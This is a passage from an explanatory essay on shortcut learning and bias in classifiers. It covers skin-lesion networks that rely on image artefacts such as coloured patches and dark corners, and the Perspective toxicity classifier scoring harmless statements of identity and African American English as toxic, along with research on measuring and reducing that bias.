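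The repair may also have left a cue, because artificial skin appeared only in benign images in the cleaned training set. The retrained network could have learned to associate it with "benign". The researchers raise this possibility but see little evidence for it. Their results do contain a small sign of it. Painting over random areas of patch-free images cut the retrained network's sensitivity from 0.868 to 0.793, more than twice the loss in the original network, and raised its specificity from 0.586 to 0.632. That rise is far too small to explain why the retrained network scored 0.993 on benign images whose patches had been painted out.

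The patches also raise the AUC substantially. Nauta and colleagues report an AUC of 0.89 on the full test set, which is a weighted average of two AUCs, one comparing malignant images with benign images that contain patches and the other comparing malignant images with benign images that don't. The network gave the patch images scores very close to zero, so the first AUC was probably close to 1. The second would then be about 0.80, which is a better guide to how the network would perform at a clinic that does not use patches.

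These estimates apply to one fairly weak classifier and to a selection of images in which nearly half the benign lesions have patches. A stronger network might rely less on the patches, and a different selection from the archive might contain far fewer.

### Dark corners

Patches appear only beside benign lesions in Nauta and colleagues' images, but researchers disagree about how closely dark corners are associated with melanoma. Bissoto and colleagues labelled seven artefacts by hand in 2,594 ISIC images and 872 images from the Atlas. The artefacts, which included dark corners, rulers, ink and patches, correlated only modestly with malignancy. By contrast, *Targeted Data Augmentation for bias mitigation* (2023) cites Mikołajczyk and colleagues, who found a strong correlation between lesion type and artefacts such as black frames and ruler marks.

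Figures from Pewton and colleagues help to explain the disagreement. They started from a collection of ISIC images with equal numbers of melanomas and other lesions. Dark corners appeared in 2,062 of the melanoma images, and the researchers had to add 1,493 non-melanoma images with dark corners to match this number, so the original collection had only 569. Their totals imply that about 42% of the melanoma images had dark corners, compared with 12% of the rest.

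On these figures, dark corners were more than three times as common with melanoma as without it, but the correlation coefficient is only about 0.34, so researchers could reasonably call the association either strong or modest. The association itself may also vary between the studies, because they used different parts of the archive.

Lesion size could explain some of the association between dark corners and melanoma. A photographer can often remove dark corners by zooming in, but Pewton and colleagues point out that this may cut off part of a large lesion. Melanomas tend to be larger than benign moles, so more of their images would keep the dark corners. A network that used dark corners would then be using size indirectly, and dermatologists also consider size.

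Pewton and colleagues trained a classifier on 5,512 images without dark corners, half of them melanomas. They then tested it on images with dark corners of different sizes, before and after painting the corners out. The figures below are for the painting method, of the two they tried, that better restored specificity on images with large corners.

| Size of dark corners | Specificity before | Specificity after | Sensitivity before | Sensitivity after |
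|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Medium | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Large | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.72 |

As with Moleanalyzer-pro, small dark corners made little difference. Large ones did much more harm than in that test, and the network classified almost every image with them as melanoma. The network had trained on far fewer images than Moleanalyzer-pro, and none of its training images had dark corners.

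The network therefore could not have learned that dark corners go with melanoma. Pewton and colleagues relate the result to earlier research describing melanomas as dark brown or black. The network may have learned to treat dark areas as a sign of melanoma and then reacted to the dark edge, much as a network might confuse blue dye with the blue of some melanomas. Adding realistic artificial corners to the training images raised specificity on images with large corners to 0.80 but lowered sensitivity to 0.39.

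Something other than the dark corners caused most of the network's difficulty with these images. Its AUC was 0.88 on held-back images without dark corners and 0.61 on images with them. Painting out the corners raised the AUC on the latter only to 0.65. Even on images with small corners, the AUC was only about 0.63, and painting them out made no real difference. The images with dark corners must have differed from the training images in other ways, perhaps because they came from different clinics or devices.

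### Can a network classify a lesion it cannot see?

In 2019, Bissoto and colleagues used a method that, unlike painting out artefacts, does not require anyone to identify them first. They hid more and more of the lesion and checked whether a network could still tell melanomas from benign lesions using what remained.

They used 2,594 ISIC images of melanomas, naevi and seborrhoeic keratoses, which are harmless, wart-like growths. First, they blacked out the inside of the lesion but left its outline visible. Next, they covered the whole lesion with a black box, which hid the outline too. Finally, they enlarged the smaller boxes to a fixed minimum size, so that most boxes covered about 70% of the picture or more. At each step they trained a new network and tested it on images altered in the same way. They also tested ISIC-trained networks on 872 images from the Atlas.

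| What the network could see | AUC on ISIC images | AUC on Atlas images |
|---|---|---|
| The whole image | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| The lesion's outline and the surrounding skin | 0.773 | 0.723 |
| The area around a box covering the lesion | 0.771 | 0.713 |
| The area around the enlarged box | 0.711 | 0.715 |

A network that received completely blank images had an AUC of 0.50, which is chance level. When the enlarged box hid the lesion, the AUC was still 0.711. Bissoto and colleagues compared this with an AUC of 0.67 for 157 German dermatologists, who had judged 100 ISIC images with the lesions visible. However, the networks and dermatologists judged different images, and only the networks had trained on thousands of examples from the same archive.

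The experiment shows that the covered images contained information about the diagnosis, but not how much an ordinary network uses this information when the lesion is visible. Bissoto and colleagues trained a separate network for each step, so the network trained on the covered images could learn only from what was left.

Bolelli and colleagues raised the more serious objection that the black box still revealed the size of the lesion. A larger lesion needs a larger box, and lesions that fill more of the image are more likely to be malignant. They used box size alone as a melanoma score, with no neural network, and got an AUC of 0.715 on their ISIC test images. When they made every box cover at least 70% of the image, the AUC was 0.622. On the images from Modena, the AUCs were 0.692 and 0.652, so the link between size and malignancy also exists outside the ISIC archive.

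Another experiment helps separate the effect of size from that of the background. In 2020, Bissoto and colleagues replaced everything outside the lesion with the average of the training images, making the background identical in every picture. With the enlarged box, almost the only information left was the box's size and position. The AUC fell from 0.711 to 0.598, close to the 0.622 that Bolelli and colleagues found using a different method. Size therefore seems to account for roughly half of the original result's margin over chance, and the background for the rest.

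The background may contain legitimate clues as well as artefacts. Bissoto and colleagues note that the surrounding skin could provide useful context. With the enlarged box, the network still reached an AUC of 0.715 on the Atlas images, which have no coloured patches to help it.

The same method also gives a limit on how much the background helped when the lesion was visible. Replacing the background lowered the AUC from 0.863 to 0.815, so everything outside the lesion, including artefacts and any useful signs in the skin, added only about 0.05 on this part of the archive. This is much less than one might expect from the covered images, although a network trained with a normal background might depend on it more.

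It is still unclear which background features the networks used. The seven artefacts correlated only modestly with malignancy, so Bissoto and colleagues suggest that the networks could have combined several weak cues. But they consider it more likely that the networks picked up subtle differences in equipment or procedure that people cannot see. Painting out visible artefacts would not remove such differences.

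### Results at another hospital

Testing on images from a hospital that did not contribute to the training data avoids some of these problems. Bolelli and colleagues trained networks on the merged 2019 and 2020 ISIC images and tested them on held-out ISIC images and on the Modena images. Only 7% of the Modena images contained rulers and 1.9% contained ink. The better network's AUC was 0.967 on the held-out ISIC images and 0.798 on the Modena images.

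Shortcuts that stopped working could explain some of this fall, but some must have other causes. Bolelli and colleagues also trained a network only on black-and-white silhouettes of the lesions, which contain no ink, skin or coloured patches, and its AUC still fell from 0.802 to 0.703. The collections probably differed in their mix of lesions and in how photographers framed them, and either difference would affect even a classifier that did not use artefacts.

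Bolelli and colleagues conclude that earlier claims of strong bias in the ISIC archive are based on inconsistent experiments, though they do not claim the archive is unbiased. Their objection about box size is convincing, but their other evidence is weaker because they altered features of the lesion and left the artefacts in place. For example, hiding the lesion's border lowered the AUC only from 0.967 to 0.961. The network may have used other medical features instead, as they suggest, but it could equally have relied on artefacts or on differences between the two merged datasets.

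The fall in performance matters to patients whatever its cause, because at a threshold of 0.5 the network detected 72% of the melanomas in the ISIC test images but 50% of those from Modena.

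## Why did toxicity classifiers score plain statements of identity as abusive?

In 2017, members of the public found that a Google toxicity classifier gave high scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay black woman". They tested it by changing words, much as researchers had edited skin images to measure how far ink or a coloured patch moved a score. Researchers at Jigsaw, the Google unit that built the classifier, found the same fault in a similar one and traced it to the training data. The word "gay" was six times as common in the toxic training comments as in the comments overall.

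### Perspective and its public demo

Jigsaw launched the classifier, called Perspective, on 23 February 2017. *Check Out Alphabet's New Tool to Weed Out the 'Toxic' Abuse* (Roberts, 2017), published in Fortune, reported that the New York Times and Wikipedia had already worked with Jigsaw for months, which had given it hundreds of thousands of comments to train on. The Economist and the Guardian had also agreed to try the classifier.

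Nieman Lab (2017), a journalism site, quoted Jigsaw's president, Jared Cohen, explaining that Perspective scored a comment by its similarity to comments people had called toxic or likely to make someone leave a conversation. A score of 87% therefore did not mean that 87% of readers would object.

Anyone could type a phrase into a box on Perspective's website and see its score. Roberts found that familiar insults scored high, as intended. But the sarcastic "nice work, libtard" scored only 4%, while the harmless "life's a bitch" scored very high. These errors suggest that the scores depended heavily on particular words. Lucas Dixon, a Jigsaw researcher, told Roberts that the tool only had to be accurate enough that people with something decent to say would no longer hesitate to join a discussion.

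Publishers adopted Perspective without waiting for a better version. In June 2017, Roberts (2017) reported that the New York Times had built it into a new system called Moderator so that readers could comment on all of the paper's top stories.

### Users compare sentences

In August 2017, Dan Luu posted examples of biased scores on Twitter. *You weren't supposed to actually implement it, Google*, a post on the blog of the language-technology project ConceptNet, then compared sentences that differ by one word.

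| Sentence | Score | With one word changed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Hello, my name is Emily" | 4% | "Shaniqua" | 21% |
| "Let's go get Italian food" | 9% | "Mexican" | 29% |
| "Christianity is a major world religion" | 37% | "Islam" | 66% |

Each pair is a counterfactual edit, so the changed word must account for the gap.

The best-known example came from Jessamyn West, a librarian in Vermont. A Wired article had used Perspective scores for 92 million comments to map toxicity across the United States, and Vermont came out as the most toxic state. After reading it, West typed descriptions of people into Perspective to see what it counted as toxic. Engadget's *Google's comment-ranking system will be a hit with the alt-right* (2017) reported that "I am a gay black woman" scored 87%, while "I am a man" was among the phrases rated least toxic. Of the sentences West tested, "I am a woman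 who is deaf" scored highest.

In further examples from Engadget's reporter, "I am a black sex worker" scored 89% and "I am a black trans woman with HIV" scored 77%. These sentences differ in several words, so their scores don't show how much each word contributed. Words other than identity terms could also produce false alarms. "People will die if they kill Obamacare" scored 95% without naming any group, presumably because of "die" and "kill".

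The AI Incident Database's *Incident 13* lists eight reports about Perspective and dates the incident to 27 February 2017, four days after the launch. The first report listed is about misspelled insults that got low scores, so the date is probably not when the problem with identity terms was discovered.

### How Jigsaw explained the scores

Jigsaw told Engadget that Perspective was still a work in progress and that it expected false positives while the tool improved. An unnamed person familiar with Jigsaw gave a fuller explanation in *Google's Jigsaw Expands Troll-Fighting Tool Amid Concerns of Racial Bias* (Roberts, 2017). The person said that comments containing phrases like "I am a gay black woman" were very likely to include swear words or other offensive language, and that Jigsaw was adding more context to its training data.

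The higher scores for some first names may have a different explanation. In an April 2018 update, ConceptNet's blogger reported Jigsaw's claim that names like DeShawn scored higher because the classifier's vocabulary didn't include them, though it did include typical white American names. A text classifier often replaces every unknown word with the same placeholder. Deliberately misspelled insults are also unknown words, so a network could learn to associate the placeholder with abuse. Jigsaw does not appear to have published a test of this. Even if the explanation is right, people with less common names still got higher scores.

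The same update reported that Jigsaw had changed the demo to label low-scoring text as "not toxic", without fundamentally changing the model.

In *Pinpointing the Bias*, a page for software developers, Google later described how the problem had escaped notice. Perspective had done well on its test set, but Jigsaw's team worried about errors in the training data, so it also audited the human raters' labels. Users still found the false positives. A second audit showed that most training comments containing terms for race, religion and gender were toxic and correctly labelled.

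The training set had too few harmless comments containing the word "gay". A label audit could not have found this problem, because it checks only the comments that are in the set, and insults containing the word were correctly labelled toxic.

### "Gay" in Wikipedia comments

Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, worked out how this imbalance affects a classifier. They trained a convolutional network on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia talk pages, where editors discuss articles, and tested it on another 31,866, of which 9.6% were toxic. The total matches the 160,000 or so Wikipedia ratings that Engadget listed among Perspective's training data. The network was a research model, not Perspective itself, but early classifiers trained on these comments also gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score.

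The researchers listed 51 identity terms and counted how often each appeared in toxic comments and in all comments. "Gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but 0.5% of all comments. If the training set had the same share of toxic comments as the test set, these frequencies also give a rough estimate of how often a comment containing each term was toxic.

| Term | Share of toxic comments with the term | Share of all comments with the term | Estimated chance that a comment with the term is toxic |
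|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.50% | 58% |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 38% |
| lesbian | 0.10% | 0.04% | 24% |
| muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 19% |
| black | 0.70% | 0.60% | 11% |
| feminist | 0.05% | 0.05% | 10% |
| bisexual | 0.01% | 0.03% | 3% |

On these estimates, Google's statement that most comments with identity terms were toxic is true only for "gay", though Google may have been describing a different or larger set of comments. A word can still become a cue even if most comments containing it are not toxic. A comment containing "muslim" was about twice as likely as average to be toxic, so a network could reduce its training error by raising the score of any comment with that word.

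Comment length was a second cue. Toxic comments tended to be shorter, and Dixon and colleagues found that their networks were sensitive to length. "I am a gay man" is only five words long and contains the word "gay", so both cues pointed towards "toxic".

The result fits the definition of a shortcut better than that of overfitting, the term Dixon and colleagues use, because the network also did well on comments held back from training, with an AUC of 0.960.

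A rough calculation shows why an ordinary test did not reveal the problem. If the test comments had the same mix as the training comments, about 160 of the 31,866 contained the word "gay", and about 67 of those were harmless. A classifier that flagged every comment containing the word would raise its overall false positive rate by less than a quarter of a percentage point. It would also correctly flag about 92 toxic comments, so the shortcut could improve its accuracy on this test.

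### A test made of templates

To find such errors, Dixon and colleagues wrote template sentences with a blank for the identity term. Harmless templates included "I am a ___ person, ask me anything", and toxic ones included "I hate all ___". They filled the blanks with every term on their list to get about 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. Every term appears in the same templates, so any difference in score between two terms must come from the terms themselves. The template also makes clear whether each sentence is toxic, which avoids most disputes over labels.

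"Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification" defines unintended bias as better performance on comments containing some identity terms than on comments containing others. It distinguishes this from unfairness, which depends on how a website uses the scores. If a classifier scores harmless comments containing the word "gay" too high, a site that deletes every comment above a threshold makes it harder for people to discuss gay life. If moderators instead review the highest-scoring comments first and publish each acceptable one as they approve it, those harmless comments may appear sooner than others. If the site publishes all reviewed comments together, the bias may not affect the writers at all.

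One measure of the bias is the false positive equality difference:

FPED = Σₜ |FPR − FPRₜ|

Here FPR is the false positive rate on all the template sentences, and FPRₜ is the rate on those containing the term *t*. If the overall rate is 10%, a term with a rate of 40% adds 0.30 to the sum, and one with a rate of 5% adds 0.05. A sum of zero means that every term has the same rate. The sum does not show whether a term's rate is above or below the overall rate. A matching sum uses the false negative rate, which is the share of toxic sentences that the classifier misses.

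Both sums depend on a threshold. Dixon and colleagues used the threshold at which the false positive and false negative rates were equal on ordinary Wikipedia comments, but they also wanted a measure that didn't need one.

The usual AUC is unsuitable for measuring this bias because it can be the same for each group even when one group's scores are much higher. For example, an imaginary classifier could separate toxic from harmless comments equally well among those containing "tall", "average" or "short", but give every comment containing "short" a much higher score.

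| Comments | AUC | Pinned AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Containing "tall" | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Containing "average" | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Containing "short" | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| All three groups together | 0.79 | – |

The AUC within each group is 0.93 because raising every score in a group doesn't change the order of its comments. Ink on every lesion likewise leaves the order of the lesions' scores unchanged. The AUC for all the comments together falls to 0.79, so we can tell there is a problem but not which group it affects.

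To solve this, the researchers used pinned AUC, which they calculated by combining the comments about one group with an equally large sample of all comments and taking the AUC of the mixture. Harmless comments containing "short" are now compared with toxic comments from the other groups and often score higher, so the pinned AUC for "short" is lower than for the other two words.

### Adding 4,620 harmless texts

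Dixon and colleagues then tried to repair the training data. For the terms with the worst imbalance, they added enough harmless text to bring the share of toxic examples down to the average for the whole dataset. They did this separately for short and long comments, because the imbalance varied with length.

The extra text came from Wikipedia articles, which the researchers assumed were harmless. They checked this by labelling 1,000 samples and found that 99.5% were harmless. They added 4,620 texts in total, under 4% of the original training set.

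Adding training data of any kind can improve a classifier, so the researchers also trained a control network with 4,620 extra texts chosen at random from Wikipedia articles. They trained each version ten times to allow for chance variation.

| Measure | Original | Random texts added | Texts with identity terms added |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC on ordinary comments | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.959 |
| AUC on template sentences | 0.952 | 0.946 | 0.960 |
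| FPED (variation in false positive rates) | 74.13 | 77.72 | 52.94 |
| Matching sum for false negative rates | 36.73 | 36.91 | 30.73 |
| Sum of pinned AUC differences | 6.37 | 6.84 | 4.07 |

The random texts did not help, so the improvement came from showing the network harmless uses of the identity terms. Dixon and colleagues had better evidence about the cause than the Heidelberg researchers had for ink, because they changed the training data and the bias changed with it.

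The improvement was partial. The false positive equality difference, which sums the gaps between each term's false positive rate and the overall rate, fell by 29%. With about 50 terms, the sum could not exceed about 50 for a single network. The published figures are higher than that, so they presumably add up all ten training runs. If so, the average gap per term fell from about 15 percentage points to about 11.

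Adding only harmless examples could have made the network miss more abuse directed at gay people. The sum for false negative rates does not suggest that it did, but that sum measures variation between terms, not the total amount of missed abuse. The AUC on ordinary comments fell by only 0.001, so any overall loss in performance was probably small.

The test sentences are also short and artificial, and they contain the same terms the researchers had set out to correct for. A good result therefore does not show that the network would handle a long, real argument about gay marriage any better. The method also requires someone to list the affected terms in advance, which Dixon and colleagues hoped later research would make unnecessary.

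### When pinned AUC hides the bias

In 2019, Jigsaw's researchers found a flaw in pinned AUC, their own measure of unintended bias. *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues) compared the original version of Perspective, TOXICITY@1, with the latest at the time, TOXICITY@6, which was trained with added data like that in the 2017 experiment.

They took the 1,514 template sentences containing "gay" and randomly deleted half of the harmless ones. The classifier had not changed, so a good measure of its bias should have stayed about the same. But the first version's pinned AUC for "gay" rose from 0.87 to 0.91, as if some of the bias had disappeared.

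Pinned AUC combines four AUCs, one for each way of pairing a harmless comment with a toxic one when either can come from the group or from the general sample. When the test set is balanced, pinned AUC is the average of the four. The most important one here compares harmless comments about the group with toxic comments from the general sample, and for "gay" it was only 0.57. The other three averaged about 0.97, which raised the pinned AUC to 0.87.

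Deleting half of the harmless sentences reduces the weight of that low AUC from 25% to about 17%, which accounts for almost all of the rise. In real discussions, comments containing "gay" are also more likely than average to be toxic, so pinned AUC would tend to understate the bias against the groups that suffer most from it.

Borkan and colleagues replaced it in their paper on nuanced metrics by reporting three of the four AUCs separately:

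- Subgroup AUC compares harmless and toxic comments that both mention the group. A low value means that the classifier cannot tell them apart.
- BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) compares harmless comments about the group with toxic comments from the rest of the data. A low value predicts false alarms.
- BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) compares toxic comments about the group with harmless comments from the rest of the data. A low value predicts missed abuse.

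An AUC falls only if some harmless comments score higher than toxic ones. To detect smaller shifts, the researchers added the average equality gap, which compares comments with the same label. For harmless comments, the gap is the probability that a comment about the group scores higher than one from the rest of the data, minus one half.

*Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey of the field, still lists pinned AUC as a way to rank groups by bias, alongside the newer measures.

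### Perspective's first and sixth versions

The newer measures show how much Perspective improved on the template sentences. The table converts the average equality gap into a percentage of pairs, so 50% would mean the term made no difference.

| Term | BPSN AUC, version 1 | BPSN AUC, version 6 | Harmless sentence with the term outscores another harmless one, version 1 | The same, version 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
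| homosexual | 0.43 | 0.91 | 100% | 95% |
| gay | 0.57 | 0.84 | 98% | 97% |
| lesbian | 0.67 | 0.98 | 97% | 91% |
| transgender | 0.93 | 0.99 | 91% | 82% |
| heterosexual | 0.96 | 1.00 | 87% | 76% |
| bisexual | 0.97 | 0.99 | 85% | 91% |

In the first version, a harmless sentence containing "homosexual" scored higher than a toxic sentence about another group in more than half of pairs. In the sixth version, the toxic sentence scored higher in most such pairs. But a harmless sentence containing "gay" still scored higher than another harmless sentence in 97% of pairs. The added data had reduced how much identity terms raised the score, but had not eliminated the effect.

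The subgroup AUC was at least 0.98 for every term in the table, even in the first version. Perspective could distinguish "I am gay" from an insult to gay people, at least in sentences this simple, but it scored both too high compared with sentences about other groups.

Word counts don't easily explain the score for "bisexual". In the Wikipedia data, the word was rarer in toxic comments than in comments overall, yet both versions of Perspective raised its score. One possible reason is that text classifiers usually represent words as lists of numbers, which are similar for words used in similar ways. A network that had learned to associate "gay" and "homosexual" with abuse could then also associate "bisexual" with it. However, the Wikipedia training set contained only about 40 comments with the word, and Perspective had other training data, so the counts may not reflect what it learned from.

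Template sentences also leave out most of the ways people talk about identity. Borkan and colleagues therefore assembled about 1.8 million real comments from online forums, a dataset now known as Civil Comments. Raters judged the toxicity of every comment, and for about 450,000 they also answered questions such as which genders or religions the comment referred to. These labels capture phrases like "same-sex marriage", which a search for identity terms could miss.

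| Comments that mention | Number | Share that is toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Any subject (the full dataset) | 1,804,875 | 8.0% |
| Women | 53,429 | 13.7% |
| Men | 44,484 | 15.0% |
| Transgender people | 2,499 | 21.3% |
| Heterosexual people | 1,291 | 22.8% |
| Gay or lesbian people | 10,997 | 28.4% |

The association between mentions of gay people and abuse is therefore not unique to Wikipedia. It was weaker here, but comments about gay or lesbian people were still 3.5 times as likely as average to be toxic. Even so, 72% of these comments were harmless.

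Both versions of Perspective showed more bias on these comments than on the templates, mostly towards false alarms. The bias was strongest for comments about Black, gay or lesbian, and Jewish people. The sixth version did better than the first on comments under 100 characters, where Jigsaw had concentrated its added data, but the two versions differed much less across comments of all lengths. Scores for short comments about Black and Asian people did not improve, and Jigsaw had added no harmless examples for those groups.

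This pattern supports the view that imbalanced data caused the bias, because the bias decreased mainly where Jigsaw had corrected the balance. The remaining gaps are harder to interpret because real comments about different groups also differ in subject and dialect, and the human raters may have judged some groups' comments more harshly.

### A later test in three languages

*Automated moderation tool from Google rates People of Color and gays as “toxic”* reports a test, probably from 2020, by AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin-based watchdog organisation. The test used 198 phrases in English, French and German and varied the description of the writer. "As a Black woman, I agree with the previous comment" scored 32% for toxicity, compared with 3% for the same sentence with "French man".

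A score of 32% would not get a comment hidden at a threshold of 50% or higher. But the same identity terms could push a mildly rude comment over the threshold when the same comment from a "French man" would pass. The pair differs in race, gender and nationality, so it does not show which mattered most.

Scores also varied by language. A sentence in which the writer says he is a gay man scored 30% in English, 5% in French and 71% in German. AlgorithmWatch suggested that the training data differed between languages. It also found that the word "Roma" did not score high, although insulting names for Roma people did. This fits the training-data explanation, because a classifier would not learn to treat a neutral word as a sign of abuse if abusers seldom used it.

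Part of the German result may be due to the language rather than the word "gay". *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which Perspective rated German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. Comparing two German sentences avoids this problem, and AlgorithmWatch found that scores differed more between descriptions in German than in the other two languages.

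According to AlgorithmWatch, the New York Times had run a similar experiment and told its human moderators about the results. Moderators who know that the word "gay" raises a comment's score can allow for it, a safeguard that is missing when a website hides comments automatically.

### Updates without notice

The 87% score from 2017 and AlgorithmWatch's 32% don't show that Perspective had improved, because they are for different sentences. The models were almost certainly different too. Borkan and colleagues could compare two numbered versions, but Hartmann and colleagues report that Jigsaw also retrained the model silently, with no list of changes and no way for users to keep a fixed version. Jigsaw announced updates only in an online group, and said that the group could not cover all of them.

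In a 2023 experiment, Pozzobon and colleagues used a later version of Perspective to rescore *RealToxicityPrompts*, a set of sentence openings for testing whether language models produce toxic text. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, so the number of toxic prompts fell by 49%. The rescoring also changed the order of 37 language models in the toxicity ranking of HELM, a widely used set of tests.

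A lower score for "I am a gay man" could mean that the bias has been fixed or that scores have fallen for all text. Researchers can tell the two apart by scoring matched sentences on the same day. AlgorithmWatch's gap between 32% and 3% is therefore more informative than either number alone.

The scores are also easy to misread as probabilities. Hartmann and colleagues explain that Jigsaw adjusted them to a collection of comments in which half were toxic. If a score of 87% meant an 87% chance of toxicity in that collection, the same score would mean a chance of about 37% on a site where only 8% of comments are toxic, as in the Civil Comments data.

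Outsiders could measure the bias, but Jigsaw did not document who the raters were or exactly how they worked. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that nobody outside the company can tell how far the disparities came from the raters, their instructions or the choice of comments. They also acknowledge that Jigsaw published far more about its failures than most companies do, including the problem with identity terms, and then ran a public competition to reduce that problem. Perspective's faults may look worse than those of rival products partly because Jigsaw let people study them.

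The errors can affect language models as well as comment sections. Hartmann and colleagues surveyed 241 papers that use or study Perspective, and in 29 of them researchers used it to filter training text for language models. A filter that gives harmless writing about gay people too high a toxicity score removes some of that writing from the training text. In 61 papers, researchers used Perspective to evaluate language models, so the same bias could affect both the training text and the evaluation.

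Jigsaw says in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that Perspective will remain active until 31 December 2026 and then close. It attributes the closure to advances in AI capabilities and lower demand for a separate tool of this kind. It will not help users move to another service.

Some of the alternatives share Perspective's problems. Detoxify, an open classifier, was trained on data Jigsaw released for its public competitions, and its documentation warns of bias against vulnerable minorities. OpenAI offers its moderation model under a name that always points to the latest version, so the model can change without users choosing to switch.

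Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets, so that researchers can study its behaviour after the closure. Researchers will not be able to use the archive for tests like West's, which require entering a new sentence, changing one word and comparing the scores.

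## Do the wrong scores come from the words, the human labels or the definition of toxicity?

A harmless comment can get a high toxicity score for at least three reasons. The classifier may have learned to treat a word such as "gay" as a sign of abuse wherever it appears. The people who labelled the training data may have marked similar harmless comments as toxic. Or the definition of toxicity may leave out who is speaking to whom, so that teasing between friends counts the same as an attack by a stranger.

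| Explanation | What goes wrong | What we should see if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Words | The classifier treats a term as a sign of abuse in any sentence | The score of a clearly harmless sentence changes when only the term changes |
| Labels | Raters mark harmless comments as toxic, and the classifier copies them | Other raters, or raters with more information, label the same comments differently |
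| Definition | The labelling rule ignores the speaker and the audience | The same words deserve different labels in different conversations |

The first explanation best fits plain statements of identity, because Google's audit found the labels mostly correct and Dixon and colleagues reduced the bias by adding harmless text that contained identity terms. It fits dialect, slurs and teasing less well.

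### Why a detector cannot ignore identity terms

Removing a ruler, ink or a coloured patch from a skin image doesn't change the diagnosis, so an ideal skin classifier would give the lesion the same score with or without it.

Identity terms are different because naming a group is often part of what makes a sentence an attack. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026), a comparison of language models as moderators, gives the example "disabled children should not be allowed in public schools". The sentence contains no insult or swear word, and if we replace "disabled children" with "dogs", it becomes an ordinary school rule. A classifier that ignored the subject of the sentence would have to give both versions the same score.

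Counterfactual edits need more care with text than with skin images, because changing an identity term can change whether a sentence is toxic. Changing "gay" to "tall" should not affect the score of "I am a gay man", but it could reasonably lower the score of a sentence that calls for gay people to lose their jobs. The tester has to know the right label for both versions.

HateCheck, a test suite that Paul Röttger and colleagues published in 2021, pairs attacks with harmless sentences that resemble them. It has 29 kinds of test, 18 for hateful text and 11 for harmless text, and covers seven groups, including women, Muslims and disabled people. Some harmless tests mention a group neutrally or positively, and others are replies that quote a hateful remark to condemn it.

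Separate results for each kind of test show which mistakes a classifier makes. A classifier that flags every sentence about Muslims will catch all the attacks on them but also wrongly flag every harmless mention. One that ignores the word "Muslim" may leave the harmless mentions unflagged but miss attacks. If the test has equal numbers of attacks and harmless mentions, the two classifiers could have the same overall accuracy.

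Röttger and colleagues used HateCheck to test two research models and two commercial products, including Perspective. All four were too sensitive to particular keywords and often flagged replies that condemned hate. Like Dixon and colleagues' templates, HateCheck puts different group names into the same sentences, so it can isolate the effect of a name. A false alarm on a reply that condemns hate is weaker evidence about identity terms, because the reply repeats the whole attack and not just the group's name.

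### Raters and African American English

Many Black Americans speak African American English (AAE), a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary. Some of its everyday expressions can sound rude to people who don't know it. If these people label the training data, they may mark harmless expressions as toxic, and a classifier that learns the labels correctly can repeat their mistakes.

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, studied several widely used sets of labelled tweets. They estimated each tweet's dialect from its wording and found that markers of African American English (AAE) were correlated with toxic labels. Classifiers trained on these tweets were up to twice as likely to call a tweet offensive if it was in AAE or if its author identified as African American.

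Sets of abusive tweets are rarely random samples, and the AAE tweets in them might have contained more abuse, so neither result shows that the raters were wrong. Sap and colleagues therefore ran an experiment on raters. Some labelled AAE tweets with no extra information, some also saw the tweet's likely dialect, and others were prompted to consider the author's likely race. Raters who saw the dialect or the race prompt were significantly less likely to call the tweets offensive than those who saw neither.

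The experiment resembles the Heidelberg ink test, except that the researchers changed what the raters knew and left the tweets unchanged. It is good evidence that labels depend on more than the text. It does not show which labels were right, because raters who have just thought about an author's race may hesitate to call even a nasty tweet offensive.

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five sets of tweets, and all of them flagged tweets in African American English (AAE) more often than tweets in Standard American English. The comparison doesn't show why, because the tweets in the two dialects were different tweets. The gap could come from particular words, wrong labels or real differences in content.

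Label errors are harder to detect than word-based shortcuts. Suppose raters wrongly mark a fifth of harmless AAE tweets as toxic, in both the training set and the test set. A classifier that reproduces the raters' labels perfectly will score 100% on the test set while wrongly flagging a fifth of harmless AAE tweets. Its worst-group accuracy will also be 100%, because it is calculated from the same labels. Collecting more tweets would not help if the same raters labelled them in the same way.

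### The same words from a different speaker

Some comments have no right label without context, even if the rater knows the dialect well and follows the instructions carefully. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) report in *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* that GPT-3.5 Turbo classified the comment "Yes you are." as toxic when it appeared alone. The comment names no group and contains no insult. It is friendly as an answer to "Am I invited?" and hostile as an answer to "I'm not an idiot".

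A classifier that sees only the comment must give the same words the same label, even if they are friendly in one conversation and hostile in another. If a comment is friendly in 60% of the conversations where it appears and hostile in the other 40%, the classifier will mislabel it at least 40% of the time, however good its training data.

In *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?*, Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021) studied "mock impoliteness", which earlier linguistic research had described as LGBTQ people trading playful insults to cope with hostility. They used Perspective to score tweets by well-known American drag queens. Perspective rated many of the drag queens' accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists.

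This result does not isolate the effect of any word, because the drag queens may have sworn more often and a white nationalist can express contempt in polite language. It does show a gap in Jigsaw's definition, under which a comment is toxic if it would drive someone out of the discussion. The definition does not specify whose reaction counts, and a mock insult may please the friend it is meant for but drive away a stranger who reads it.

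### Reclaimed slurs

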